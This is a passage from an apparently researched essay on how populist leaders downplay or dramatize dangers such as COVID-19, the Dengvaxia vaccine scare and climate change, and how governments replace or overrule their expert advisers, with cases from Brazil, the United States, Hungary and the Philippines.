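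The sharpest American test of what a leader's words do comes from April 17, 2020, when Trump tweeted "LIBERATE MICHIGAN", "LIBERATE MINNESOTA" and a similar message about Virginia. All three states had Democratic governors and stay-at-home orders. *Elite Cues and Noncompliance* (Dickson and Hobolt, 2024) uses Facebook's location data to compare Republican-majority counties in those states with Republican-majority counties in other states under similar orders. Both groups of counties had voted for Trump in 2016, so prior beliefs are much less likely to explain a difference between them. Movement rose in the targeted counties for four days, peaked on April 21 and was back to the level of the other Republican counties by April 22. Democratic-majority counties showed no clear change. Arrests of white Americans for assault, disorderly conduct and vandalism also rose in the three states, but the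 increase was clearly distinguishable from zero only on April 19.

Dickson and Hobolt call the effects relatively small and short-lived. Their estimates may be too low, since Republicans in every state could read the tweets, and the gap may have closed on April 22 because people elsewhere had started moving more too. But Trump did not choose his targets at random. Protesters had gathered in Michigan's capital on April 15, and a group called Liberate Minnesota demonstrated on the day he tweeted. Dickson and Hobolt found that protests, infections, arrests and mobility in the previous week did not predict which states he named, but with only three targeted states, they could easily have missed a real difference.

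Studies differ on how long the wider partisan gap lasted. *Pandemic Politics* (2021), which covers March to August 2020, describes strong partisan patterns in movement at the outbreak that faded as Republican leaders sent mixed messages. *A tale of two pandemics* describes a gap that persisted into February 2021, even among people at high risk from the virus. Neither finding shows much about how long a single statement affects behavior, because once going out is normal in a town, the habit can continue without further encouragement from the president.

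### Did supporters already agree?

Comparing a place with itself before and after a speech controls for beliefs that stay constant. If Bolsonaro's voters had always been less afraid of illness, that difference would have shown up before March 15 as well. The comparison does not rule out that they would have tired of staying home sooner than others even without the speech. A poll cited by Argentieri Mariani and colleagues, taken between the demonstration and the broadcast, suggests that his voters were not yet firmly opposed to restrictions. They were less likely than other Brazilians to expect many deaths (43% against 50%), but more likely to support closing nonessential businesses (49% against 42%).

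Razafindrakoto and colleagues found no link between Bolsonaro's vote share and uptake of routine vaccines in 2017 and 2018, or in 2019, his first year in office. A link appeared in 2020 and strengthened through 2022, so his supporters evidently had no long-standing distrust of vaccines. *Populism and health* separates Bolsonaro's 2018 vote share from the right-wing vote share in 2014. The 2018 share was associated with more cases and deaths and the 2014 share with fewer, so conservatism alone seems a poor explanation. The two vote shares overlap heavily, though, so the result rests on places that swung toward Bolsonaro, and those may have been unusual in other ways.

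These designs cannot separate the reactions of a leader's supporters from those of his opponents. In a made-up example, 40% of phones stay home in both kinds of town before a speech. A one-point gap appears afterwards if the share falls to 39% only in the president's strongholds, or if it rises to 41% only in the other towns because the speech alarmed his opponents. Ajzenman and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the sum of the two reactions. Phone data also describe towns rather than individual voters. Mayors loyal to Bolsonaro may have relaxed restrictions or their enforcement, in which case policy caused some of the apparent effect of his words. Experiments that randomly vary the messenger avoid most of these problems, but they usually record what people say rather than what they do.

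The clearest evidence of cause and effect concerns particular speeches and tweets, whose effects were about a percentage point or lasted about a week. The large, lasting differences in deaths and vaccination come from the comparisons that are worst at separating the leader's influence from other causes. Small effects repeated over two years could well add up to a large one, and the vaccination results suggest that they did, but nobody has measured the total directly.

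### Why leaders do it

Precautions cost money and restrict freedom immediately, and everyone can see who ordered them. If they work, the disaster does not happen, and nobody can name the people it would have killed. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

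When a danger is serious but unlikely, the odds also favor a leader who does nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a disaster during a president's term. Of 20 presidents who dismiss the warning, about 19 would leave office looking sensible, and the experts who warned them would look like alarmists. This tempts any politician, but populists have an added advantage because their supporters already distrust the experts.

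Playing down a danger is even easier in a federal system, because other officials can impose the precautions. Bolsonaro could blame governors for unemployment while their restrictions reduced the deaths that voters might blame on him. Of Brazil's 27 governors, 25 said they would keep distancing measures in spite of him. He also took credit for a cash transfer that Congress had enlarged, listing it among his government's own measures in his March 31, 2020 address. In the United States, Trump's administration issued guidelines on April 16 that left the pace of reopening to governors. The next day, he called for the liberation of three states whose governors were using that discretion.

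### When it costs votes

Bolsonaro lost the presidency in October 2022 by less than two percentage points. In *Bigmouth Strikes Again*, Maturano, Menezes-Filho and Komatsu (2024) tried to estimate how many votes he lost because of the pandemic. His supporters took more risks, so comparing votes in towns with many and few deaths would not have isolated the pandemic's effect. The researchers therefore used each municipality's distance from the nearest one with over 50,000 people, which they treated as a source of differences in deaths unrelated to politics. The virus spread by road from larger towns, so it reached more isolated municipalities later, when vaccines were closer and hospitals less crowded, and fewer people there died.

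Maturano and colleagues estimate that each COVID-19 death per 1,000 inhabitants lowered his vote share by one to two percentage points. That is 7 to 10 votes per death in the average municipality, and about 6.55 million votes in the first round. They calculate that he would have won with 15% fewer deaths. No other candidate suffered a similar loss, and voters seemed to favor lax restrictions, so they conclude that people were punishing his reckless talk, not incumbents in general or the policy itself.

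A weakness of the method is that remote places may have moved toward Bolsonaro for reasons unrelated to the virus, such as farm incomes. Between 2018 and 2022, his support rose slightly in small municipalities and fell in large cities. Maturano and colleagues adjust for many local characteristics, including the role of agriculture, and find that isolation does not predict deaths from other causes. These checks make the direction of the effect credible. Concluding that the pandemic decided the election requires more confidence in the effect's exact size, though the race was so close that even a much smaller effect would have been enough.

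In a 2021 study, Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth found that Trump did worse in the 2020 election in counties with more COVID-19 cases, and estimated that he would probably have been re-elected if there had been 5% fewer cases. But voters returned him to office in 2024. In Mexico, López Obrador also played down the virus, and the country's official death toll was among the world's five highest. He remained popular throughout his term, and his party's candidate won the 2024 presidential election with about 60% of the vote. Large increases in the minimum wage probably mattered more to many Mexicans than his handling of the pandemic.

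Some voters did punish leaders for downplaying COVID-19, but that danger was unusually hard to dismiss. People died within weeks of the leaders' speeches, doctors could name the cause on each death certificate, and newspapers printed the total every day. When Bolsonaro's government stopped publishing the daily count in June 2020, Brazilian news organizations compiled their own. Few other risks are as easy to count. Death certificates from heat waves seldom list climate change as a cause, and most of the harm from today's emissions will come after the leaders who dismissed the warnings have left office.

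## How leaders dramatize a danger

During the Ebola scare of 2013 and 2014, before he held office, Trump posted over a hundred tweets calling the disease a "plague like no other" and the Obama administration incompetent. In January 2020, as president, he said that the United States had the coronavirus "totally under control". Lasco (2020) compares the two episodes in *Medical populism and the COVID-19 pandemic*. Politicians gain by dramatizing a danger that they can blame on somebody else, and leaders in office can do this too, especially if an emergency would give them new powers.

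### Performing a crisis

Moffitt (2014), in *How to Perform Crisis*, argued that populists also produce crises, whereas most research on populism and crisis asked whether crises help populists win. He distinguished a crisis from a failure, which is something that goes wrong, such as a bank collapse. A failure becomes a crisis only when people widely see it as a symptom of a deeper problem and demand decisive action. Somebody has to persuade them to do so, and Moffitt divided this persuasion into six steps, which can overlap or come in a different order.

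The politician first picks a failure, preferably one that already worries voters, then links it to other failures and adds a deadline. In her first speech to the Australian parliament in 1996, Pauline Hanson connected immigration with unemployment, foreign debt, family law and interest rates, described these together as a crisis of multiculturalism, and gave the country "10 to 15 years to turn things around". The politician then names the culprits, sets them against the people, and stages events that the media will want to cover. In 2008, Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez used his own television show to order troops to the Colombian border.

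The fifth step is to offer a simple solution and a strong leader to carry it out. The solution is usually to remove the culprit, and the politician presents any court or legislature that objects as part of the problem. The last step is to keep the crisis going. Chávez did so by widening the blame from the old parties to the domestic opposition and then to a conspiracy led by the United States. The Dutch populist Geert Wilders tried switching his focus from Islam to the euro in 2012, and his party lost nine seats.

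Any government may take some of these steps after a hurricane or a financial crash. Moffitt thinks two of them distinguish populists, who always divide the people from an enemy and need the crisis to continue, whereas most governments want it to end.

Moffitt found the steps by studying politicians whom researchers already agreed were populists. His model therefore describes how a performance works, but it cannot show how often populists stage one or whether it wins votes. COVID-19 does not fit the model neatly. In *Performing Crisis?*, Roberts (2022) uses the pandemic under Trump to argue that a crisis can hurt a populist instead of offering a chance to show decisive leadership.

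### Medical populism

Moffitt treats populism as a political style, and Lasco and Curato (2019) apply that idea to health in *Medical populism*. They define medical populism as a style in which leaders perform a health crisis in a way that sets the people against the establishment. They contrast it with a technocratic style, in which leaders let experts take charge and calm the public.

Lasco lists four components. Leaders simplify the problem, for instance by promising a quick cure. They dramatize it with talk of war, emergency or conspiracy. They divide society vertically, by turning people against elites such as drug companies, or horizontally, by turning them against outsiders such as migrants. They also make knowledge claims about where a disease came from, how it spreads or what cures it.

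The two accounts differ most over leaders who deny the danger. Moffitt's populist has to make a failure look bigger. In Lasco's account, calling COVID-19 "a little flu" is also a way of simplifying it, so Bolsonaro counts as a medical populist even though he denied that there was much of a crisis. Lasco argues that Bolsonaro made a spectacle of his denial, with publicized visits to bakeries and supermarkets. Unlike Moffitt's model, medical populism has no set sequence and does not require the crisis to last. Lasco's account also includes knowledge claims, whereas Moffitt's populists argue mainly about who is to blame.

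Because medical populism covers both denial and lockdowns, most leaders in 2020 would probably have shown some of its features. Even Singapore's government, which Lasco considers technocratic, made a show of giving masks to every household while saying, in line with the consensus at the time, that they were unnecessary. Lasco warns against sorting leaders into populists and technocrats. *What is Medical Populism?* objects that the concept ignores medicine's own power and controversial history, which could make a fair grievance look like showmanship. The concept's four components seem more useful for examining a particular speech or policy than for classifying a leader.

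### Chloroquine as a simple cure

In March 2020 a French team reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug closely related to chloroquine, seemed to clear the coronavirus quickly. The study covered only 36 patients, and the journal retracted it in 2024. Within days of the report, Trump tweeted that the drug, taken with an antibiotic, could be one of the biggest "game changers" in the history of medicine. Bolsonaro told Brazilians that "God is Brazilian and the cure is there" and had army laboratories make chloroquine. When he caught the virus in July, he held up a box of hydroxychloroquine to supporters outside his palace and presented his recovery as evidence that it worked.

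A cheap pill gave both presidents a simple answer to a complicated problem, and it made a good prop. It also let them sound scientific while they defied scientists. At these moments they accepted that the disease was real but promoted the pill, which required almost nothing of anyone, in place of the distancing that experts recommended.

Bolsonaro's recovery did not show that hydroxychloroquine worked, because most infected people recover without treatment. The RECOVERY trial, in British hospitals, randomly assigned 1,561 patients to the drug and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27% of the patients on the drug had died, compared with 25% of the others. The researchers announced on June 5, 2020 that the drug did not save lives, and ten days later the US drug regulator withdrew the drug's emergency authorization. Hoping that the drug would work was reasonable in March, but the evidence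 was against it by July, when Bolsonaro held up the box.

Experts also made mistakes. The day before the RECOVERY announcement, *The Lancet* retracted a paper linking hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates, because nobody could verify its data. The drug's supporters had good reason to complain about that paper, but the RECOVERY trial did not depend on it.

### The Dengvaxia scare

The Philippine dispute over Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, began with a sound warning. Dengue is a mosquito-borne virus, and a second infection is usually more dangerous than the first. In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving schoolchildren the vaccine, made by the French company Sanofi Pasteur, and about 830,000 received at least one dose. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine protected children who had already had dengue but raised the risk of severe illness in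 those who had not. The American dengue researcher Scott Halstead and others had warned of this possibility in 2016.

Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, estimated the vaccine's effect on the vaccinated Filipino children, assuming that 85% of them had already had dengue. For every 100 severe cases expected over five years without the vaccine, their results imply that it would prevent about 79 and cause about 8, leaving a total of about 29. These figures are uncertain, partly because they come from trials in which nearly every child received three doses, while fewer than half of the Filipino children did. Still, the program probably did much more good than harm. The World Health Organization recommended that countries test people for past infection and vaccinate only those who had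 had it.

By the time Sanofi made its announcement, Duterte's government had replaced the one that introduced the vaccine. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* (Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues, 2022) describes what followed. A blogger called the program a "genocide against Filipino children". The Public Attorney's Office, a government agency, investigated one child's death with a televised autopsy. Some officials claimed children had died because the previous government was corrupt. In *Medical populism*, Lasco and Curato use the scandal as an example of vertical division.

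The scare also follows Moffitt's steps closely, except that no single leader directed it. In August 2019, six months after his government had banned the vaccine, Duterte said he was open to using it again. The autopsy was weak evidence because it could show that a child had died of dengue, but hardly whether the child would have lived without the vaccine.

Reñosa and colleagues interviewed 19 policymakers who worked on vaccination, one of whom called the affair a "political circus". Legal investigations often kept the doctors who had run the program from speaking publicly, although people were eager to hear from them. Vaccination rates for other diseases fell, and measles and polio outbreaks followed in 2019.

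*Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) estimates from survey data that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell by 23 percentage points between late 2015 and the end of 2019, with a plausible range of 6 to 40 points. The Philippines dropped from the world's top ten for vaccine confidence to 70th or lower. Confidence had begun to recover by 2018, mainly in the importance of vaccines and less in their safety.

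It is hard to say how much of this the politicians caused. Sanofi's announcement would have frightened parents anyway, and routine vaccination had already been falling for several years, partly because of supply shortages. But the officials who blamed corruption for children's deaths gave parents a reason to distrust the whole health department, not just one vaccine.

The dispute has outlasted Duterte's presidency. In October 2026, the country's anti-corruption court acquitted several officials of graft, including Janette Garin, the health secretary who had introduced Dengvaxia (Laqui, 2026, *Sandiganbayan acquits Garin in Dengvaxia vaccine case*). In December, Garin and other doctors filed perjury complaints against Tony Leachon over his sworn testimony about the vaccine program (Antonio, 2026, *Doctors file raps vs Leachon over Dengvaxia*).

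### Emergency powers in Hungary and the Philippines

On March 30, 2020, Hungary's parliament allowed Orbán's government to rule by decree with no end date, and made publishing false or distorted facts punishable by up to five years in prison. The opposition accepted some of the emergency powers but objected that they had no time limit. Parliament withdrew the powers on June 16, but the government declared a new emergency that November when infections rose. In May 2022, as the pandemic emergency was about to end, parliament amended the constitution to allow emergencies over wars in neighboring countries. Orbán declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day. The virus and the war were both real, but one crisis replaced another and the powers continued, as Moffitt describes in his last step.

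Rodrigo Duterte, the president of the Philippines, at first mocked the danger of Covid-19. In February 2020 he said he wanted to slap the virus, and on March 11 he was still making fun of people who avoided crowds. Five days later he announced a lockdown of Luzon, the country's main island, on national television with police and military generals beside him. The Filipino sociologist Randolf David called this the "optics of power". On April 1 Duterte told police and soldiers to shoot dead any troublemakers who put their lives in danger. When cases surged in the city of Cebu in June, he sent a retired general there with soldiers and tanks. He and his spokesmen blamed the *pasaway*, or disobedient people, most of whom were poor.

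Leaders can invoke science and still practice medical populism. Duterte, for example, said that "COVID is science, period", and in April he promised that an "antibody" would be available in May.

### How many populists took COVID-19 seriously

The Tony Blair Institute's *Pandemic Populism* (2020) classified 12 of 17 populist leaders as having taken Covid-19 seriously by August 2020.

| Response | Leaders |
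|---|---|
| Downplayed the virus | Lukashenko (Belarus), Bolsonaro (Brazil), López Obrador (Mexico), Ortega (Nicaragua), Trump (United States) |
| Serious and liberal | Borisov (Bulgaria), Babiš (Czech Republic), Conte (Italy), Maduro (Venezuela) |
| Serious, with some illiberal elements | Netanyahu (Israel), Vučić (Serbia), Rajapaksa (Sri Lanka) |
| Serious and illiberal | Orbán (Hungary), Modi (India), Duterte (Philippines), Morawiecki (Poland), Erdoğan (Turkey) |

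The institute judged how seriously leaders took the virus mainly by their policies. It classified them as downplaying the virus if they withheld statistics, failed to impose a lockdown as cases grew, or fired health officials who wanted to do more. It gave less weight to personal behavior. Borisov was fined for not wearing a mask in a church, but the institute classified him as taking the virus seriously because he had closed schools and restaurants before France did.

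The institute called a serious response illiberal if the leader took emergency powers with few limits, enforced the rules with unusual harshness, or turned them against opponents. A leader could follow expert advice on what the rules should be and still fall into this group. All five leaders in the group were what the institute calls cultural populists, who define the people by ethnicity or religion. The institute suggests that such leaders use an emergency to pursue conflicts they already have, which is plausible but hard to establish from five cases.

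The count is good evidence against the belief that populists simply deny danger, which is based largely on Trump and Bolsonaro. But it does not show that the other 12 leaders dramatized the virus. Babiš imposed a lockdown before anyone in his country had died and took no unusual powers, as a cautious leader of any kind might have done. The coding is also lenient about timing, since it counts Duterte and Conte as taking the virus seriously even though both played it down at first.

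Meyer, who did the coding, later added Janez Janša of Slovenia, whose response was serious and liberal and who had been omitted by mistake. That brought the number of serious responses to 13 of 18. Meyer also noted that some leaders did not stay serious. Modi's government declared victory too early, then let political rallies and the Kumbh Mela, a huge religious gathering, go ahead shortly before India's deadly wave of 2021. Because the institute did not code other governments in the same way, only cross-national studies can show whether populists downplayed the virus more often than others did.

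### What happens to the experts' message

A leader who takes up a warning can act on it very fast. Modi locked down India with four hours' notice, when the country had fewer than 500 known Covid-19 cases. Populist leaders can also reach people who would ignore a scientist, as Trump did in Republican-leaning counties when he took the virus seriously.

But the response then depends on the leader's continued interest. Once a president has declared victory, health officials who disagree are in a weak position, because they work for the president. Lasco makes this point about Trump in *Challenging world leaders amid medical populism* (2020).

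Leaders who dramatize a danger also favor visible measures. Lasco warns that lockdowns and mass testing can take priority over contact tracing and hospital capacity, which attract less attention. According to the institute, Philippine police had arrested almost as many people for breaking curfew as had been tested for the virus. Modi gave four hours' notice of his lockdown, which made it dramatic but stranded migrant workers far from their home villages.

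Finally, leaders who dramatize a danger need to blame people rather than a virus. After an outbreak at a Muslim missionary gathering in Delhi, people accused Muslims of spreading the disease on purpose, and some attacked them. Blaming a group is a cruel way to fight an epidemic and probably a poor one, since people who expect blame have a reason to hide their symptoms.

### Telling a staged measure from a working one

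A measure can be theatrical and still work. Singapore's masks reassured people and also turned out to be useful. A good test is whether the measure would reduce the danger if nobody filmed it. Contact tracing would, but tanks would not slow a virus, except perhaps by frightening people into staying home.

Another useful question is what result would count as failure. The RECOVERY researchers decided in advance to count deaths within 28 days, and they published the result even though it was disappointing. Bolsonaro never named a result that would have changed his mind. A government that means to solve a problem usually says which number should fall, keeps publishing that number even when it rises, and keeps funding staff after the announcement.

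Emergency powers should end at a set date or threshold, and the Hungarian law of March 2020 had neither. Observers can also check whether the leader's supporters must follow the same rules as everyone else. India's strict lockdown looks less like a health measure given the rallies that followed.

An effective response to the risk from Dengvaxia required testing children before their first dose and monitoring those who had already had one. The Philippine government did part of this. It set up hotlines, monitored the vaccinated children and gave them priority treatment in public hospitals. Some of the policymakers told Reñosa and colleagues that even these measures used up resources meant for other child health programs.

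## How governments replace or overrule their expert advisers

Officials whose job is to measure a danger keep measuring it after a leader has dismissed it. A government can usually overrule its advisers, because they only advise, but it then has to explain in public why it knows better. Replacing them avoids this, since new advisers can provide the opposite conclusion in the name of the same institution.

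The process tends to run in six steps, and different safeguards apply at each.

| Step | What the government does | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Discredit | Accuses the advisers of bias, error or corruption | Published data that outsiders can check |
| Remove or bypass | Dismisses them, or makes the decision without them | Fixed terms and laws that require consultation |
| Appoint dissenters | Fills the seats with people who reject the usual view | Rules on qualifications and balance |
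| Issue a rival assessment | Sets up a report or committee to contradict the established view | Open-meeting laws and review by other experts |
| Use it as a legal ground | Cites the new assessment as the reason for a decision | Public comment and the duty to answer objections |
| Defend the decision in court | Argues that judges may not review it, or that the reasons were adequate | Judges, if somebody has standing to sue |

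Few governments take all six steps. Bolsonaro's government mostly stopped after the third. The two American cases below reached court, largely because US agencies must give reasons for their decisions and can take those reasons from a rival assessment.

### Brazil's deforestation count

INPE, Brazil's space research institute, tracks clearing in the Amazon with a fast satellite system that alerts environmental inspectors and a slower annual survey that measures the total area. In June 2019 the alerts covered 88% more forest than a year earlier. President Bolsonaro called the figures false and questioned the motives of INPE's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão. Galvão called the president's behavior cowardly and refused to resign. On August 2 the science minister dismissed him before his four-year term ended.

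The government's one fair criticism was that a single month's alerts are a poor measure of the trend. INPE designed the alerts to guide inspectors, and clouds can hide a clearing for months, so a June alert may record clearing that happened in April. The annual survey does not have this problem. When INPE published it that November, it showed that clearing had risen by almost 30%, to the highest level in over a decade.

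Dismissing Galvão did not change INPE's deforestation figures. An air force officer took over as interim director, and the staff kept publishing. INPE's data were public, and other groups, including the Brazilian institute Imazon, analyzed satellite images independently, so a false figure would have been easy to expose. The government still had some control over when the figures came out. INPE's 2021 report, which showed the most deforestation in 15 years, was dated October 27, but the government released it on November 18, just after that year's UN climate conference ended.

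Accurate figures on forest clearing remained available under Bolsonaro, but they did not ensure enforcement. Environmental inspectors issued fewer fines while clearing increased.

### Brazil's health ministers

Brazil had four health ministers in the first 13 months of the pandemic. The first, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, was a doctor who defended distancing in daily press conferences. In a poll in early April 2020, 76% of Brazilians approved of his ministry's handling of the crisis and 33% approved of President Jair Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro dismissed him on April 16. Nelson Teich, a cancer specialist, lasted less than a month and resigned while Bolsonaro was pressing him to recommend chloroquine more widely. Eduardo Pazuello, an army general without medical training, took over, and within days the ministry issued guidance that extended the drug to mild cases.

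In October 2020 Brazil's health minister, General Eduardo Pazuello, agreed to buy 46 million doses of a Chinese vaccine, but President Jair Bolsonaro publicly canceled the deal. Pazuello then appeared beside Bolsonaro in a video and said that the president gave the orders and he obeyed.

Informal advisers had more influence than the ministry's experts. A Senate inquiry in 2021 described a "parallel cabinet" that included a cancer doctor, a virologist, a businessman, a congressman and one of the president's sons. Some of them denied that the group existed, and because it had no official status, there are few minutes or records of votes to show whether it did. Mandetta told the senators that at one meeting he had seen a draft decree to add COVID-19 to the approved uses on chloroquine's label.

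Antonio Barra Torres, the head of Brazil's drug regulator, testified that he had rejected the idea at that meeting. He was an ally of Bolsonaro and had joined him at the demonstration of March 15, 2020. But the law did not allow a president to rewrite a drug label, and the regulator's directors had fixed terms, so Bolsonaro could not dismiss them at will. In January 2021 they unanimously authorized the Chinese vaccine. The Supreme Court had by then confirmed that states and cities could set their own health restrictions. These limits on the president's power protected expert advice more effectively than any minister did, since Mandetta lost his job even though he was popular and had the better evidence.

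### The American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. By law, insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to patients. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose support Kennedy needed for confirmation, said he had received assurances about the committee.

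On May 27, 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. bypassed the CDC's vaccine advisory committee by ordering the agency to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. On June 9 he dismissed all 17 committee members, and two days later he named the first replacements. He also removed representatives of medical societies from the groups that review evidence for the committee, calling the societies special interests.

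The new members voted in June against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September they moved COVID-19 vaccines from routine use to case-by-case decisions. At the same meeting, they recommended against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox shot for children under four (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In December they voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B if the mother had tested negative.

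The administration made the largest change without going through the committee, even though it had chosen the members itself. That December, Trump ordered a comparison with other rich countries because, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Begins Process to Align U.S. Core Childhood Vaccine* (2025), the United States was "a high outlier". Martin Kulldorff, who had chaired Kennedy's new committee, wrote the resulting assessment with Tracy Beth Høeg, a senior official at the drug regulator. On January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, used it to cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11.

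The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 and later added these decisions to the case. The government's lawyers argued in *Defendants' Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that courts could not review the schedule, that the CDC could change it without consulting the committee, and that the committee was fairly balanced.

Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, mostly disagreed. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on March 16, he found that the new schedule was probably unlawful because the CDC had skipped the committee and given no reason except the president's memorandum. He also found that the new appointments probably broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced for the work they do. Of the 15 members then serving, at most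 six seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management. Kennedy had chosen members in under four months, a process that had previously taken about two years.

Murphy blocked 13 appointments, the January schedule and the new committee's votes. The ruling was preliminary, based on who would probably win, and gave the doctors only part of what they sought. Murphy declined to block Kennedy's May 2025 order because it might not count as a final decision and later changes might have replaced it.

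The administration appealed only the block on its appointees. Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that at the hearing on October 6, the chief judge of the appeals court complained that Murphy had not explained what gave him the authority to suspend them. The complaint has some force, because Murphy had found fault with the qualifications of nine members but suspended all 13 whom the doctors had challenged. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, listed no decision as of late October.

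### A schedule by presidential order

A court that blocks bad advice cannot supply good advice to replace it. The committee did not meet between Murphy's ruling and the October hearing, and canceled two meetings. Stobbe, in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026), described the effect in September, shortly after the drug regulator approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults.

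Trump also tried to get the same schedule by other means. In May, according to CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to 'realign' childhood vaccine recommendations*, he told the CDC and the committee to review the administration's assessment and take "any appropriate steps" to follow it. On August 10 he issued the recommendations himself in an order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). In it, he blames litigation for the delay, recommends 11 vaccines for all children, the same number as in the blocked schedule, and calls for splitting the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots once separate products are available. Those products could take up to a decade to become available, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New Executive Order Undermines Child Health* (2026).

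At the signing, Trump described a vaccination "the size of a bottle of soda" going into a small child, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Signs an Executive Order on Vaccination Schedules* (2026). Most childhood vaccine doses are half a milliliter, about a tenth of a teaspoon.

Moving the decision to the president has a legal advantage, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. That act lets judges strike down poorly reasoned agency decisions, and it was one of the laws Murphy relied on. But agencies that carry out the order remain subject to the act, and the order does not change the statute that ties insurance coverage to the committee's advice. Two weeks later, Kennedy asked the public to comment on how the government should classify vaccines (Dunleavy, *After Trump order, RFK Jr. seeks input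 on US pediatric vaccine recommendations*, 2026). The request may be a way of building the written record that the January decision lacked.

Most of the practical resistance has come from outside the federal government. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025. Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned that doctors might lose their protection from lawsuits if they departed from the CDC's schedule. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to make joint recommendations. Brown found in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026) that by August 2026 many pediatricians no longer felt able to send families to the CDC for information, and some were writing their own. Fourteen states and the governor of Pennsylvania backed the doctors on appeal in State of Arizona et al.'s *Brief of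 Amici Curiae* (2026).

States can do this because they, not the president, decide which vaccines children need for school. The August order is meant to weaken that power. It directs the attorney general to support lawsuits over exemptions and tells agencies to check that states receiving grants comply with federal law. Insurance coverage is also vulnerable. In September 2025 the main insurers' association promised to keep covering every vaccine then recommended, but only through the end of 2026. Even if every clinic still stocks every vaccine, parents who get different lists from their president and their pediatrician have to decide whom to trust. According to the academy's president, quoted in Stein's *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (2026), doctors should tell parents who ask that the science has not changed.

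### A rival report on climate change

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for limits on car emissions and supported later rules for power plants. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump told the agency to reconsider the finding. In April the administration dismissed about 400 scientists and other experts who were writing the next National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires.

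That spring the energy secretary, Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, recruited four scientists and an economist to a Climate Working Group. All five were well-known critics of mainstream climate science or policy. They had real credentials; John Christy and Roy Spencer, for example, maintain a widely used satellite temperature record. The group wrote its report in about two months, without public meetings. It accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term increase, and that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good.

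The Energy Department released the report on July 29, 2025, and the EPA cited it the same day in a proposal to repeal the 2009 endangerment finding. More than 85 climate scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages that accused the group of choosing convenient studies and misrepresenting others. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine responded with a review they funded themselves, and concluded in September that the finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger.

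Wright said he wanted an open debate and had invited public comments. But two environmental organizations sued over the group's secrecy, and he dissolved the group on September 3, the day after the comment period closed and before it had answered the objections. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Murphy also applied to the vaccine committee two months later.

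The EPA completed the repeal on February 12, 2026, and abolished its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then it had dropped the argument that the science was wrong and was relying mainly on legal grounds. It said that the Clean Air Act covers pollution that harms people locally or regionally, and that Congress had never clearly authorized the agency to decide a question as large as climate policy. It added that cutting emissions from American vehicles would have too little effect on the global climate to matter. The scientists' replies and the lawsuit had probably made the working group's report too risky to use, although the agency may always have preferred the legal argument.

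The critics discredited the report but did not save the finding. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal within a week, and a coalition of states followed. The challengers have to overcome an argument about what a statute means, which 400 pages of climate science only partly answer. If the Supreme Court accepts the EPA's reading, a later president could not restore the finding without a new law from Congress, whereas a defeat on the science would have been much easier to reverse.

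### What civil servants do

Committees and ministers change, but permanent officials continue to collect the data and write the drafts. When they think an order is wrong, they can resist it, leave or keep quiet.

The White House fired CDC director Susan Monarez less than a month after the Senate confirmed her in July 2025. She testified that Kennedy had told her to approve the vaccine committee's recommendations in advance and to dismiss senior scientists, and that she had refused. Kennedy disputed her account. Three senior CDC officials resigned when she was fired. Their resignations drew public attention to the dispute but also removed three of Kennedy's opponents from the agency. The EPA put about 140 employees on leave soon after they signed a public letter of dissent that summer.

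Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni found a similar pattern in Italy by comparing towns where a populist had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where one had narrowly lost. Such towns should be alike in most other ways, so the comparison is fairly good evidence of cause and effect. Under populist mayors, more senior officials left, mainly because the mayor forced them out, and the share of officials with postgraduate degrees fell. More public contracts also ran over budget. The study covers town government rather than technical work such as assessing vaccines, but both depend on skilled staff.

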